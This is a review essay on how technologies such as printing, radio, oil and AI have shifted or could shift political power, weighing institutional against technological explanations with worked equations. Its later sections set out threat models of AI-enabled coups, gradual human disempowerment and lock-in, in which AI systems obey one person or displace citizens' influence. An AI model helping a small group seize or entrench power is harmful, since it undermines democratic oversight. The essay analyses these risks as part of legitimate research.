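Boix expects AI surveillance mostly to help whoever is already in power. China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017, and AI makes it much cheaper to search what they record. But he thinks strong democratic institutions could prevent the worst abuses, so the effect will depend on where each country starts. Although his argument starts from technology, this conclusion is close to the institutional view. In the equation, it corresponds to a negative *c* and a positive *d*. With *b* = 1, *c* = −0.5, *d* = 0.25 and the other terms at zero, a country at 7 stays at 7, while a country at 3 falls to 2.

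### The same device in different places

The main objection to all these theories is that the same technology can have opposite effects in different places. The printing press did in Western Europe and the Ottoman Empire, if the usual contrast is right. Car factories are a more recent example. In 1929 Ford agreed to help the Soviet government build a plant at Nizhny Novgorod, modelled on its own in Michigan. In the winter of 1936–37, General Motors workers in Flint, Michigan, sat down beside their machines and stopped production for 44 days, until the company recognised their union. An assembly line is easy to stop, and in the United States that gave workers a new source of actual power. Soviet workers had similar lines but no right to an independent union, and they could be sent to a labour camp for striking.

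This is a serious problem for anyone who claims that a technology always has a certain effect, but less so for Orwell, who claimed only a tendency. A cheap weapon could make revolts succeed more often even if many still fail, just as smoking causes cancer although most smokers never get it. Testing for a tendency would require comparing many societies to see whether *c* stands out from the variation around it, but Orwell offered only a handful of examples, which he picked because they fitted his claim.

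Some of the variation also comes from people who choose a design for its political effects. Winner describes how Cyrus McCormick II fought a union of skilled iron moulders at his Chicago reaper factory in the 1880s. To break the union, he installed expensive moulding machines that unskilled workers could operate. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the company gave them up after three years, but by then the union was gone.

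### When choices matter most

Some political scientists argue that such fights can change a whole society during critical junctures. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. The economic, cultural and organisational pressures that normally limit leaders become weaker, so leaders have more options, and their choices are hard to undo later.

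A critical juncture does not have to end in change. A period when leaders seriously considered a new system and narrowly rejected it still counts. Researchers who study only the cases that ended in change will get a distorted picture, so Capoccia's work on Europe between the world wars includes democracies that survived a crisis as well as those that collapsed. A juncture can also affect one institution without affecting others. For example, the rules for a new technology may be open to change while the constitution stays fixed.

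Economists often explain lasting arrangements as the result of many small accidents, but Capoccia and Kelemen argue that this leaves out power. In a standard example of the economists' account, cars arrive on an island with no traffic rules, slightly more drivers happen to keep to one side, and eventually everyone does. In France, however, officials imposed a keep-right rule on Paris in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of Europe.

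They also suggest a way to score how critical a period was:

*score = [(P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁)] × ln(T₁ / T₀)*

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the period, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the period, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. Suppose a government spends two years deciding who may own broadcasting stations, and its decision raises the chance of a state monopoly forty years later from 20% to 80%. The score is 0.6 / 1.22 × ln 20, or about 1.5. If the chance had already been 75%, the score would be 0.12.

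Capoccia and Kelemen do not expect historians to calculate such scores. They intend the formula to clarify arguments about which decisions mattered, and its probabilities are judgments about events that never happened. The formula is even less useful to a forecaster, who does not yet know how long the results will last. The theory does imply that at such times the error in the equation will be large and openness scores will predict poorly.

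### Who makes the gains spread?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology makes everyone better off only if it makes employers want more workers and workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. They reject the belief that everyone eventually benefits regardless, which they call the "productivity bandwagon". Acemoglu's 2025 framework shares much of this but gives more weight to the institutions a society starts with.

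Employers' demand for workers depends on what one more worker would add, which can fall even as average output per worker rises. For example, a workshop where 10 people make 100 chairs a day might buy machines, keep 2 people and make 120 chairs a day. Output per worker would rise from 10 chairs to 60, but the owner would have no use for a third worker. If the machines instead let the workshop make new kinds of furniture that needed skilled staff, the owner might hire more people and have to pay them better.

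Most of the history in the book covers times when one or both conditions were not met. Medieval lords and monasteries controlled the mills and kept most of the benefit. The cotton gin, which separated cotton fibre from seeds, made planters in the American South rich and led them to move enslaved people west and work them harder. In Britain, workers' pay rose little during the first decades of industrialisation, while their hours grew longer and their cities filthier. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the later improvement to technologies such as railways, which created new kinds of jobs, and to workers who organised, won the vote and forced employers and Parliament to make concessions.

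It is hard to tell how much the organising contributed. British real wages rose considerably between the 1850s and the 1880s, yet unions had only about 750,000 members in 1888, roughly one worker in twenty. Demand for labour may explain most of the rise. But many male workers in the towns gained the vote in 1867, and politicians could respond to them whether or not they had joined a union. Demand for labour and workers' political power grew in the same decades, so their effects cannot be separated in the British case.

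The two theories also differ about whose choices matter. Capoccia and Kelemen focus on leaders, officials and judges, while Acemoglu and Johnson put more hope in unions, reformers and public opinion. Someone forecasting the effects of AI would watch different people depending on which theory is right.

### Radio in Germany

The best evidence that control of a technology matters more than the technology itself comes from German radio. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) studied how radio affected support for the Nazis before and after Hitler took power. German stations carried little politics for most of the 1920s. Around 1929, the democratic Weimar government introduced political news that favoured its own side. President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, and the stations then broadcast Nazi propaganda up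 to the election on 5 March, the last in which other parties could compete.

The economists used signal strength the way Rubin used distance from Mainz for printing. They predicted it from the position and power of the transmitters and the shape of the land. A hill between a town and a transmitter weakens reception regardless of what the townspeople think of Hitler. Suppose the Nazi vote rose by 16 points in places with a poor signal and by 14 points in similar places with a good one. The estimated effect of better reception would be the 2-point difference.

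Transmitters stood near large cities, where people voted differently anyway, so the economists adjusted for the social make-up of each area. They also found that, as expected, reception made no difference to the Nazi vote in elections held before radio became political.

Once pro-government news began on the radio, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could receive it. During the campaign of early 1933 the effect reversed, and Nazi support grew faster in areas with good reception. In an earlier version of the paper, the economists reported that about a month of Nazi control had cancelled all of the earlier negative effect. Under the dictatorship, radio also brought the party new members and led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities.

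Radio did not determine the national result in either period. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in 1928 and 37.3% in July 1932, despite years of hostile broadcasts. By March 1933, when they won 43.9%, their paramilitaries were also attacking opponents in the streets. The study can separate the effect of radio from that of the violence only to the extent that the violence was no worse where reception was good.

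Even so, the technology does not easily explain the change of direction. The transmitters and most of the listeners were the same in March as in January, but different people decided what to broadcast. Hitler's appointment was also far from inevitable. Hindenburg had refused to make him chancellor in August 1932, and the Nazi vote fell to 33.1% in November. A small group of conservative politicians, led by the former chancellor Franz von Papen, then persuaded Hindenburg to change his mind. This is the kind of choice that Capoccia and Kelemen have in mind, and an openness score from 1928 could not have predicted it.

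Radio hurt the Nazis while they were in opposition and helped them once they were in government, so in both periods it helped whoever was in power. Orwell's defenders can reply that this fits his rule, which would treat radio as dangerous because transmitters were expensive and few, even though receivers were cheap. But controlling the transmitters did not guarantee control of the audience. Adena and colleagues found that Nazi broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and reduced support for the Nazis' anti-Jewish policies in places with little such history.

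An institutionalist can cite the same evidence. Germany's Post Ministry had held a majority of the national broadcasting company since 1926, and von Papen's government took the remaining private shares into public ownership in 1932. Hitler therefore gained control of the whole network when he became chancellor, and he addressed the nation on 1 February 1933. In the United States, where private companies owned most stations, a new president would have had to take them over first. On this reading, the rules that existed before 1933 explain why one appointment could bring every station in the country under Nazi control within days.

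The study cannot settle this disagreement because it compares places within one country, all under the same constitution and broadcasting law. It therefore cannot measure the effect of those rules. To do that, researchers would need to compare several countries that all had changes of government and radio, but different rules about who owned it.

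## The view that advanced AI makes past cases a poor guide

Historical evidence about technology and power comes from societies that needed most of their people. Printing, electricity and radio changed how people worked and what they knew, but rulers still depended on people to produce goods, fight wars and pay taxes. Some researchers think that AI will end this dependence and that forecasts based on earlier technologies will then fail.

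Their argument has four steps:

1. People in power shared it largely because they needed others as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and officials.
2. Every earlier general-purpose technology left that need in place.
3. AI that can do this work will remove the need.
4. Relations between institutions, technology and power that held while the need existed may therefore not hold afterwards.

An extra term in the equation for openness and technology makes the fourth step clearer. Let *L* be how much a state depends on its citizens, from 0 to 1, and let *h* be the openness that full dependence supports. Leaving out the technology and trend terms gives:

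*openness afterwards = a + b (openness before) + hL + error*

If *L* was close to 1 in every past case, researchers can estimate only the sum *a* + *h* from the data. Suppose that sum is zero and *b* = 1, so that a country scoring 8 stays at 8. If *a* and *h* are both zero, the country still stays at 8 when AI brings *L* down to 0. If *h* = 3 and *a* = −3, it falls to 5. More data on printing or electricity would not distinguish these possibilities. Researchers need cases in which rulers depended less on their people, and states funded mainly by oil revenue come closest.

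### Why people in power gave some of it away

The evidence for the first step comes mostly from the history of voting rights. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research on why elites extended these rights. It focuses on reforms that leaders started or helped along, because these have been more common and longer-lasting than revolutions.

War was one reason, because rulers needed large armies of civilians and could raise them more easily from men who had political rights. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Wars also cost money, and people who paid higher taxes demanded a vote in return. Industry was another reason. By the late nineteenth century, factory owners in Britain and the United States needed educated workers, so public schooling began to benefit the rich as well as the poor. Von Knebel admits that this explanation has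 a gap, because the gains from schooling took decades to arrive and were spread across the economy, so a single factory owner had little reason to support it.

He gives less weight to the fear of armed revolt. Countries with many guns in private hands are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and it still took NATO air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Acemoglu and Robinson, by contrast, put the threat of revolution at the centre of their explanation. Under both explanations, AI would reduce governments' need to appease the public, because automated soldiers and police would reduce the need for conscripts and make revolts easier to put down. Von Knebel suggests that governments may still have to appease the public if autonomous weapons become cheap enough for ordinary groups to own, although terrorists and criminals would have the weapons too.

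Need may also explain why democracies lasted. Von Knebel cites a 2019 paper by Acemoglu and co-authors, who found that income per person rises by about 20% after a country democratises. Democracies have also won an unusually large share of their wars, possibly because they choose them more carefully. They have also handled information better than Soviet central planners did. He thinks this last advantage is the most likely to disappear, since AI could let a dictatorship process information centrally on a scale that Soviet planners could not.

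His review cannot establish how much of democracy would survive without these supports. It largely leaves out democratic neighbours and a country's earlier experience of political pluralism, which he considers less central and harder to influence. These might sustain a democracy after its elites stopped needing the public. His evidence also concerns why elites granted the vote, which is a different matter from taking it away. As *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out, people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI when AI accounts for much of the economy. In Acemoglu's terms, they would lose actual power first and keep formal power for some time.

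### Decline, drift or seizure

Researchers who accept the argument disagree about who would gain power. Von Knebel expects it to be human elites. As automation makes them richer and the public less useful, they have more to lose and less to gain from elections. He thinks they might still provide basic services to secure their own power, as the Gulf monarchies do, and that such governments could be very stable because they would have popular support.

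Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that even elites could lose control. They say people keep an economy or a government working in their interests partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. People also have influence that nobody intended, because an economy that runs on human labour has to keep its workers alive, trained and reasonably willing. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI takes over the work, most people would lose their wages and then their influence as customers. The government would collect more of its taxes from AI profits and have less reason to educate people. AI would also replace soldiers and officials who might have refused an order.

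This can happen without anyone planning it. Companies and states that keep people in charge of their decisions may lose out to rivals that do not. The companies that gain can then spend their profits on changing the law and public opinion, which makes the process harder to stop. Kulveit and his colleagues think people could become richer throughout the process while losing their say in what the economy produces. In the extreme case, people could become unable to afford land or energy because AI systems could use them more profitably.

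Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a more sudden change in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems replaced them and obeyed one person, a small group could take power, even in an established democracy. This could happen before AI replaced most workers, because AI would only need to do the military and government jobs in which refusal matters most. To reduce the danger, they recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

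The signs of danger therefore differ between these accounts. If von Knebel is right, rising inequality and shrinking armies are bad signs. For the process that Kulveit and his colleagues describe, a better sign is the share of government revenue that still comes from people's work. None of these would give much warning of a coup, which depends mainly on who can give orders to the most capable systems.

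*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual accounts for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The assumption is doubtful because people would probably lose their jobs before their votes, and they could elect a government that restricted AI. Generous benefits might not prevent this, since *What is Work For?* (2026) cites research finding that workers displaced by technology drifted towards populist parties even where the state compensated them. A populist government might slow AI down, but it might instead use AI to strengthen its own hold on the country.

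### States that live on oil

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the danger an "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that some economists and political scientists see in countries rich in oil or minerals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises their argument that every industry in an automated economy could become like oil extraction, in which the owners of capital can produce wealth with very little human labour.

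The political half of this idea dates from 1970, when the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the concept of the rentier state to describe governments that rely on income from abroad, such as oil revenue, instead of taxing their own people. Such a government has less need to bargain with its citizens and can use the money to buy the support of important families and the army.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after he adjusted for income and other differences. He suggested that oil money lets governments keep taxes low, pay for large security forces, and become rich without the educated, specialised workforce that pressed for democracy elsewhere. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that oil states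 were 50% more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that such comparisons between countries are misleading. Suppose a desert monarchy scores 2 for openness both before and after it finds oil, while Denmark, which has little oil, scores 10. Comparing the two suggests that oil lowers a country's score by eight points, although the monarchy's score never changed. Haber and Menaldo therefore collected data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past. They found no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and in many of their tests greater reliance was associated with slightly more democracy.

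Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2012), using Haber and Menaldo's own data and models but separating the earlier period from the later one. In the published version, they concede that there may have been no resource curse before the 1970s, but they find a pronounced one from about 1980. They think the difference comes from who received the money. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments gained control of it and rulers could start using it to pay for armies and patronage.

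If they are right, the same resource had different political effects depending on who collected the income, much as German radio did when control of the stations changed. Ross's original data, which began in 1971, would also have covered the period in which an effect was easiest to find. A country whose AI income goes to companies abroad could lose its jobs without its ruler gaining anything comparable to oil revenue, while the ruler of the country where those companies pay tax might gain a great deal.

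Oil is still an incomplete test. Most of the debate is about whether oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic, whereas the question for rich democracies is whether AI would end a democracy that already exists. Few secure democracies have found enough oil to stop depending on taxpayers. Norway is the usual counterexample to the claim that oil harms democracy, and *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) credits it with investing its oil profits in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway still needs its workers, who pay a large share of its taxes, so its *L* in the equation never fell very far.

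Kuwait is a harder case for both sides. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) noted that Kuwait was less autocratic than expected for a country so dependent on oil. Its elected parliament could question and remove ministers, and in 2006 it voted to remove an ailing emir. But the parliament's power depended on the ruling family's tolerance. Emirs suspended parliament in 1976 and 1986, and in 2024 another emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

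Oil states also need people in ways that a fully automated state would not. They employ their own citizens as police and officials, and many rely on foreigners for much of the other work. Oil reduces a ruler's dependence on taxpayers, while AI might also reduce his dependence on workers, soldiers and clerks. AI could therefore have a much larger political effect than oil, even if both work in the same way.

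### Do earlier institutions still predict what happens?

Even if rulers' need for labour matters, existing institutions may still matter when that need falls. *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) examines why some resource-rich countries, such as Nigeria and Venezuela, grew slowly while others, such as Botswana and Norway, grew fast. Its results concern economic growth and do not directly show who gained political power.

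In their model, entrepreneurs can either produce goods or try to grab a share of the income from resources, for example through bribery or political influence. Let λ be how much of that income a producer receives for every unit that a grabber receives. When λ = 0, grabbers take everything, and when λ = 1, grabbing has no advantage. If *R* is the income from resources and *P* is the total profit when everyone produces, people stop grabbing only if λ is at least:

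*R / (R + P)*

This threshold is 0.5 when resources and production are worth the same, and 0.9 when resources are worth nine times as much. Institutions that cope well with a small windfall may therefore fail to cope with a large one. Below the threshold, extra resources make the country poorer, because entrepreneurs leave production and the remaining businesses lose customers.

Mehlum and his colleagues tested this on 87 countries between 1965 and 1990. They scored institutions from 0 to 1 by averaging ratings of the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk that the state will seize property and the risk that it will break contracts. They measured resources as exports of raw materials divided by national income, and estimated:

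*effect of resources on yearly growth = −14.34 + 15.40 (institutional quality)*

If these exports rise by 10% of national income, a country with a score of 0.4 grows about 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly, while one with a score of 0.9 hardly slows down. The harm disappears at 0.93, which only 15 of the 87 countries reached. When the economists counted only minerals, which are easier to seize than farmland, both coefficients became larger and the harm disappeared at about 0.60.

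This is also amplification, but of differences in growth rather than openness. In a companion article, *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* (2006), the three economists also discuss a "double resource curse", in which resources both slow growth and make bad institutions worse. That would widen the political gap between countries too.

The result has some weaknesses. The interaction between resources and institutions falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance when African countries are left out. The institutional ratings begin in the early 1980s, most of the way through the period, so growth may have improved some of the scores that are meant to explain it. Mehlum and his colleagues point to later work that used instrumental variables to address this and generally found the same pattern, although some estimates were no longer significant. The index in the original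 study also leaves out competitive elections.

The oil evidence therefore supports the first step of the argument better than the fourth. Governments that need their people less seem to find it easier to remain closed, at least since the 1970s. But earlier institutions still helped to predict which countries did well from their resources. A forecaster could reasonably expect institutions to keep some predictive value as AI spreads, and could give more weight to corruption and the control of revenue than to elections alone. The model, however, gives a reason to doubt this for very advanced AI. If income from AI becomes many times larger than all other profits, the threshold approaches 1, and countries that handled oil well could still fail.

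### Is AI replacing labour yet?

The third step, that AI will remove the need for people, is still a prediction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. This length was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks with checkable answers. US unemployment that month was 4.0%, although HRD America also reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) that hiring had stalled.

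The two figures measure different things. METR's tasks are largely in software, and most jobs also include work that is harder to check or delegate. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking for work, and it does not show whether workers who keep their jobs have become afraid to ask for a raise. It is also a poor measure of whether a government could do without its citizens. The figures do show that AI's progress in software has not yet produced mass unemployment in the United States.

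Pay can also be a misleading guide to who gains power. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that workers in twelve industrialised economies receive a larger share of total income than the share that would maximise their wages. A technology that reduced their share could therefore raise their wages. Owners of capital would still pull further ahead, and the paper warns that this could threaten democratic governments if workers own little of the capital.

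Earlier warnings about machines replacing workers were mostly wrong. In 1927, the US labour secretary, James Davis, asked whether mechanisation "dispenses with" workers. Economists later called such fears the "Luddite fallacy", because new technology created more and better-paid jobs than it destroyed. Workers who lost their jobs could find other work. Computers mainly replaced routine tasks and raised the pay of many people who did other kinds of mental work, but *What is Work For?* cites preliminary evidence that AI affects routine and non-routine mental work alike. Kulveit and his colleagues make a similar comparison with the calculator, which did the arithmetic but left people to decide what to calculate, whereas AI can increasingly do both.

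Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a different reason to expect slow change. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that the use of AI lags far behind its invention where mistakes are dangerous.

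If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, forecasters can keep using evidence from electricity and the internet for some time. Employers and governments would also still need people for years, giving people time to write rules about taxes, ownership and the control of weapons. Kapoor and his colleagues see existing institutions as a source of stability but think they need serious reform.

Slow change could still lead to the same outcome. Kulveit and his colleagues expect a gradual process, so evidence that AI spreads slowly does not refute them. To refute them, Kapoor and his colleagues would have to show that some important work will always need people, or that people will choose to keep doing it. Delays also vary between organisations. A regulator can make a drug company wait for a trial, but a general who fears a rival army may not wait for approval. The parts of the state that matter most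 for a coup might therefore automate before most offices do.

### If the arrangements become permanent

Other writers accept that AI could break the patterns of the past and conclude that this makes today's institutions even more important. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade, while people and institutions would make decisions no faster than before. If events had moved ten times as fast during the Cuban missile crisis, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Some safeguards, such as agreements to share power and reforms of slow institutions, would therefore have to be in place before the rapid progress began.

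AI could also make whatever arrangements exist at that point unusually hard to change. Automated soldiers and officials would not desert, retire or quarrel over succession as humans do, so Forethought warns that a new ruler's grip on power could be more stable than any before it. The same stability could protect a constitution if the AI systems obeyed the law and ignored illegal orders from whoever was in office.

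The order of events then matters a great deal. Take the country that scores 8 and would fall to 5 if its government no longer needed its people. It may stay at 8 for a very long time if it builds AI systems that enforce its constitution before that happens, but it may get stuck at 5 if it waits until its citizens have lost their influence. Its openness score today would not show which of these will happen. The outcome could depend on quite narrow details, such as whether the legislature has to approve the instructions that military AI follows.

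In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that writers on lock-in and gradual disempowerment make the path to a good future look too narrow. Market economies with democratic governments have survived many predicted crises, and Goldstein and Salib think these writers underestimate the institutional dynamics that made this possible. But liberal societies got through those crises while governments and employers still needed their citizens, and that need could explain their success equally well. Goldstein and Salib recognise this problem and examine whether the usual arguments for markets and democracy would still hold after transformative AI. The strongest part of their case is therefore their reasoning about why these institutions work, because the historical record cannot separate the merits of the institutions from the effects of the need for labour.

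### Where the views part

One of three remaining disagreements is whether a technology changes power more in open societies or in closed ones. The findings on Atlantic trade and on printers in German-speaking Europe conflict on this question.

Another question is whether a country's form of government or control of the technology's market better predicts who gains power. Ross and Andersen's account of the 1970s supports market control, since oil appeared to strengthen rulers only once they collected the profits. But a country's form of government can determine who gets control, as it did in Germany in 1933.

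The third disagreement is whether estimates from past technologies apply to AI at all. Kapoor and his colleagues would use them for at least the next stage of AI's spread, while Kulveit and his colleagues would expect them to fail as machines took over people's work. Printing, electrification, the internet and mobile money can provide evidence on the first two disagreements but much less on the third, because rulers still needed their people in all those cases.

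## Printing: were its political effects larger in open or in closed places?

Printing seems to have widened political differences between the Ottoman Empire and Western Europe but narrowed them between cities in German-speaking Europe. Both findings can be right, because the sultans had much more control over who could print than German lords did.

### Why the sultans held back the press

Coşgel and colleagues trace the restrictions on printing to the sultans' reliance on religious scholars, whose whole hierarchy the sultans controlled and paid. The scholars taught, judged disputes and gave the Friday sermon in the sultan's name. They could also declare a tax lawful. In the sixteenth century the chief jurist Ebu's-su'ud ruled that a tithe could be as much as half of the harvest instead of a tenth.

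The scholars' authority depended on teaching by word of mouth. Before a student could pass on a text, he had to read it aloud to his teacher and show that he understood it. Printed books would have let people learn without a scholar, and the sultan would have found it harder to persuade people to pay taxes.

European rulers had less to lose from printing. The Church had lost much of its ability to legitimize kings by the end of the thirteenth century, and universities had ended the monasteries' control of book production. A ban would also have been hard to enforce because printers were free to move.

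In Coşgel and his colleagues' model of the ruler's decision, if free use of the press would double output, allowing it multiplies the ruler's revenue by 2*e*<sup>γ</sup>, where γ is the effect on his legitimacy. If γ is −0.4 for a European king and −1.2 for a sultan, the king's revenue rises by 34% and the sultan's falls by 40%, so the same invention can benefit one ruler and seriously harm the other. These values are only illustrative, since the economists infer the sign of γ from the history and do not measure it.

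The restriction applied to Arabic script, in which Muslims wrote Ottoman Turkish. Armenians could print in their own alphabet from the 1560s, as Jews already did in Hebrew. Officials could police a typeface more easily than they could read every book. The sultan even allowed two Italian merchants to import books in 1588.

It is not clear how the restriction began. Many histories state that Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and that his son renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death, but nobody has produced the edict, and the Ottoman archives hold none from before 1553. The evidence for some kind of ban is indirect. When the sultan gave İbrahim Müteferrika permission to print in 1726, the edict said printing would be "unveiled like a bride", which suggests that someone had been hiding it. All the printed books in Arabic script that historians have found in the empire from the period up to 1700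 came from abroad.

By 1726 the sultans relied less on the scholars and more on local notables, who collected taxes and organised public services. The notables' influence did not depend on controlling what people learned. The top of the religious hierarchy had become a closed aristocracy, and 11 families supplied half of the 58 chief jurists appointed between 1708 and 1839. The press had become less dangerous to the sultans, although they still kept religious subjects out of print until 1802.

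### Scribes, readers and type

Scribes may also have caused the delay. They had an obvious reason to oppose printing, and their guild in Paris held it up for about 20 years. But a guild would have needed a ruler's help to hold it up for nearly three centuries, and the ruler's choice to help would still need explaining.

Weak demand is a more serious possibility. Historians put Ottoman literacy at only 2–3% even around 1800, compared with 10–30% in sixteenth-century Western Europe, and Ottoman wages were lower too. Müteferrika printed just 17 books before he fell ill in 1743, as one would expect if few people wanted them. Coşgel and his colleagues instead attribute the low output to his monopoly and the ban on religious subjects. They note that the industry grew quickly once the government relaxed the rules, with six new presses publishing 278 books in the decade after 1831. However, only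 22% of those books were on religion, so the end of the religious ban cannot explain most of the growth. By then the state was also ordering school books and newspapers, and more people could probably read.

Arabic script made printing harder and more expensive, but it didn't prevent it, and printers in Italy were using the script by the early sixteenth century. Low demand and political restriction may have reinforced each other, since people have little reason to learn to read when there are few books.

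The Ottoman case is good evidence of selective adoption, but it does not show how printing would have affected Ottoman politics if Muslims had been free to use it. To learn about that effect, researchers need to study closed places where presses operated anyway.

### Rival printers and the Reformation

Printing in German-speaking Europe was spread over many cities and, at first, lightly regulated. Martin Luther circulated his criticisms of the Catholic Church in 1517, and printers soon spread them from city to city. Rubin's study had compared cities with and without a press. Dittmar and Seabold asked whether the number of competing printing firms in a city also mattered.

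The study covers every known book and pamphlet printed in the region between 1450 and 1600, more than 108,000 publications. It includes over 190 cities and towns, 55 of which had printing before 1517. The median city with a press had two printing firms.

Nobody had recorded which publications were Protestant, so Dittmar and Seabold inferred it from the wording of the titles, which were often long. In *New Media and Market Structure* (2017), an early draft that was later revised, they started with 459 authors whose religion is known and measured which phrases Protestants and Catholics each preferred. Titles that mentioned the "sacrament of the altar", for example, were more likely to be Catholic. The method classified 86% of these authors correctly.

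Cities with one more printing firm just before the Reformation produced about 20% more Protestant content. The difference was especially clear between cities with two or three firms and cities with one or none. These estimates account for differences in city size, earlier output and local institutions.

Local politics helps explain this. City councils were important customers for printers, and they mostly opposed the reformers at first. If a city's only printer published Luther, it could lose council work, and the council might invite in a competitor. Where there were several firms, usually only one had the council's contracts, and the others had to find something else to sell. Many printers would publish either side. Johan Knappe of Erfurt published both Luther's work and the papal bull condemning him. Books were expensive to transport, so it mattered what local firms were willing to print.

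### What happened when a printer died

Cities with several printers may have been more open to new ideas anyway, so Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths as a source of chance variation in competition. Entering the trade was hard because equipment cost between 4 and 10 years of a skilled worker's wages, and established firms often agreed to limit competition. A death could break up these agreements and let newcomers in. In Venice, the two largest printers formed a syndicate in 1480, but both died within a year and it dissolved.

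A city with ten printers will usually see more deaths than a city with one. The economists therefore allowed for how many firms each city had in 1498–1507, and then looked at deaths between 1508 and 1517. Each death went with about one extra firm in that decade. The 2017 draft gives these estimates of how much each extra firm raised the chance, in percentage points, that a city would print a given number of titles between 1518 and 1554:

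| Titles printed | Protestant, simple comparison | Protestant, using deaths | Catholic, simple comparison | Catholic, using deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 6 | 13 | 0 | 22 |
| 25 or more | 8 | 14 | 1 | 24 |
| 50 or more | 8 | 18 | 4 | 5 |

The simple comparison suggests that competition helped Protestants and made little difference to Catholics. But in the estimates from printers' deaths, competition also increased Catholic printing, at least up to 25 titles. Dittmar and Seabold acknowledge that they cannot consistently rule out an equal effect on both sides. Competition may have produced more religious argument of every kind, which would still have hurt the Catholic Church because it had previously had no serious rival.

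*The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) found a sharp rise after 1517 in religious printing in German, the language ordinary people spoke. The rise was strongest in Protestant cities but also occurred in Catholic ones, and the pattern was similar for books on other subjects.

### Free cities and cities under lords

From the 1520s, many cities passed ordinances that reformed the church, set up public schools and reorganised help for the poor. The most important result for political forecasting is that competition among printers strongly predicted these legal changes in cities under a feudal lord's jurisdiction, but only weakly in the Holy Roman Empire's "free cities", where the council could decide most policies for itself (Dittmar and Seabold, 2015).

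Suppose, for example, that half of all free cities pass a reform law, whether they have one printer or three, while among cities under lords, 15% do so with one printer and 40% with three. The gap between the two kinds of city is then 35 percentage points with one printer and only 10 with three. This is levelling, because competition between printers makes more difference where people have less political freedom.

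A likely reason is that people in free cities had other ways to press for reform. Under a lord, people who wanted change had to know that others would join them, and pamphlets could help them learn this. In Wittenberg, where Luther lived, the territory's ruler had forbidden changes to worship. The city magistrates lost control of the popular movement and eventually acted against the ruler's wishes.

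If most free cities were going to reform anyway, competition could have made little difference there, and the weak result would be poor evidence of how printing works in open societies. The ordinances are also a narrow measure of political openness, because a city could open a school and dismiss its priests while its lord kept all his powers over taxes and courts.

Even so, the result gives forecasters a reason to measure how concentrated a technology's market is separately from how open a country's politics are. Two cities under similar lords would get the same openness score, but the one with three printers would be more likely to change its laws than the one with a single printer. According to the 2015 findings, the number of firms is most informative where the openness score is low.

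This only works while rulers leave the printing market alone. Lutheran printing flourished in Leipzig for a few years, but then the local duke restricted it until his death. Nuremberg was a free city, but its council also pressed printers not to publish Lutheran tracts in 1521, though popular pressure later led it to adopt the Reformation. Dittmar and Seabold therefore counted the printing firms that existed before 1517, when Luther had not yet given anyone a reason to control the market.

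### Does the result hold up in later versions?

Dittmar and Seabold report the contrast between free cities and lords' cities in the abstract of their 2015 paper, for both Protestant content and legal change. The main text of the 2017 draft gives no separate estimates for the two kinds of city. The abstract of the 2019 version, *New media and competition*, does not mention the contrast, and neither does their summary for LSE.

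The later versions may have dropped this finding to save space, since they also cover business books and economic growth. But forecasters should put less weight on it than on the broader finding that competition affected what printers published, which appears in every version. According to the summary, book prices in a city fell by 25% when another firm entered the market.

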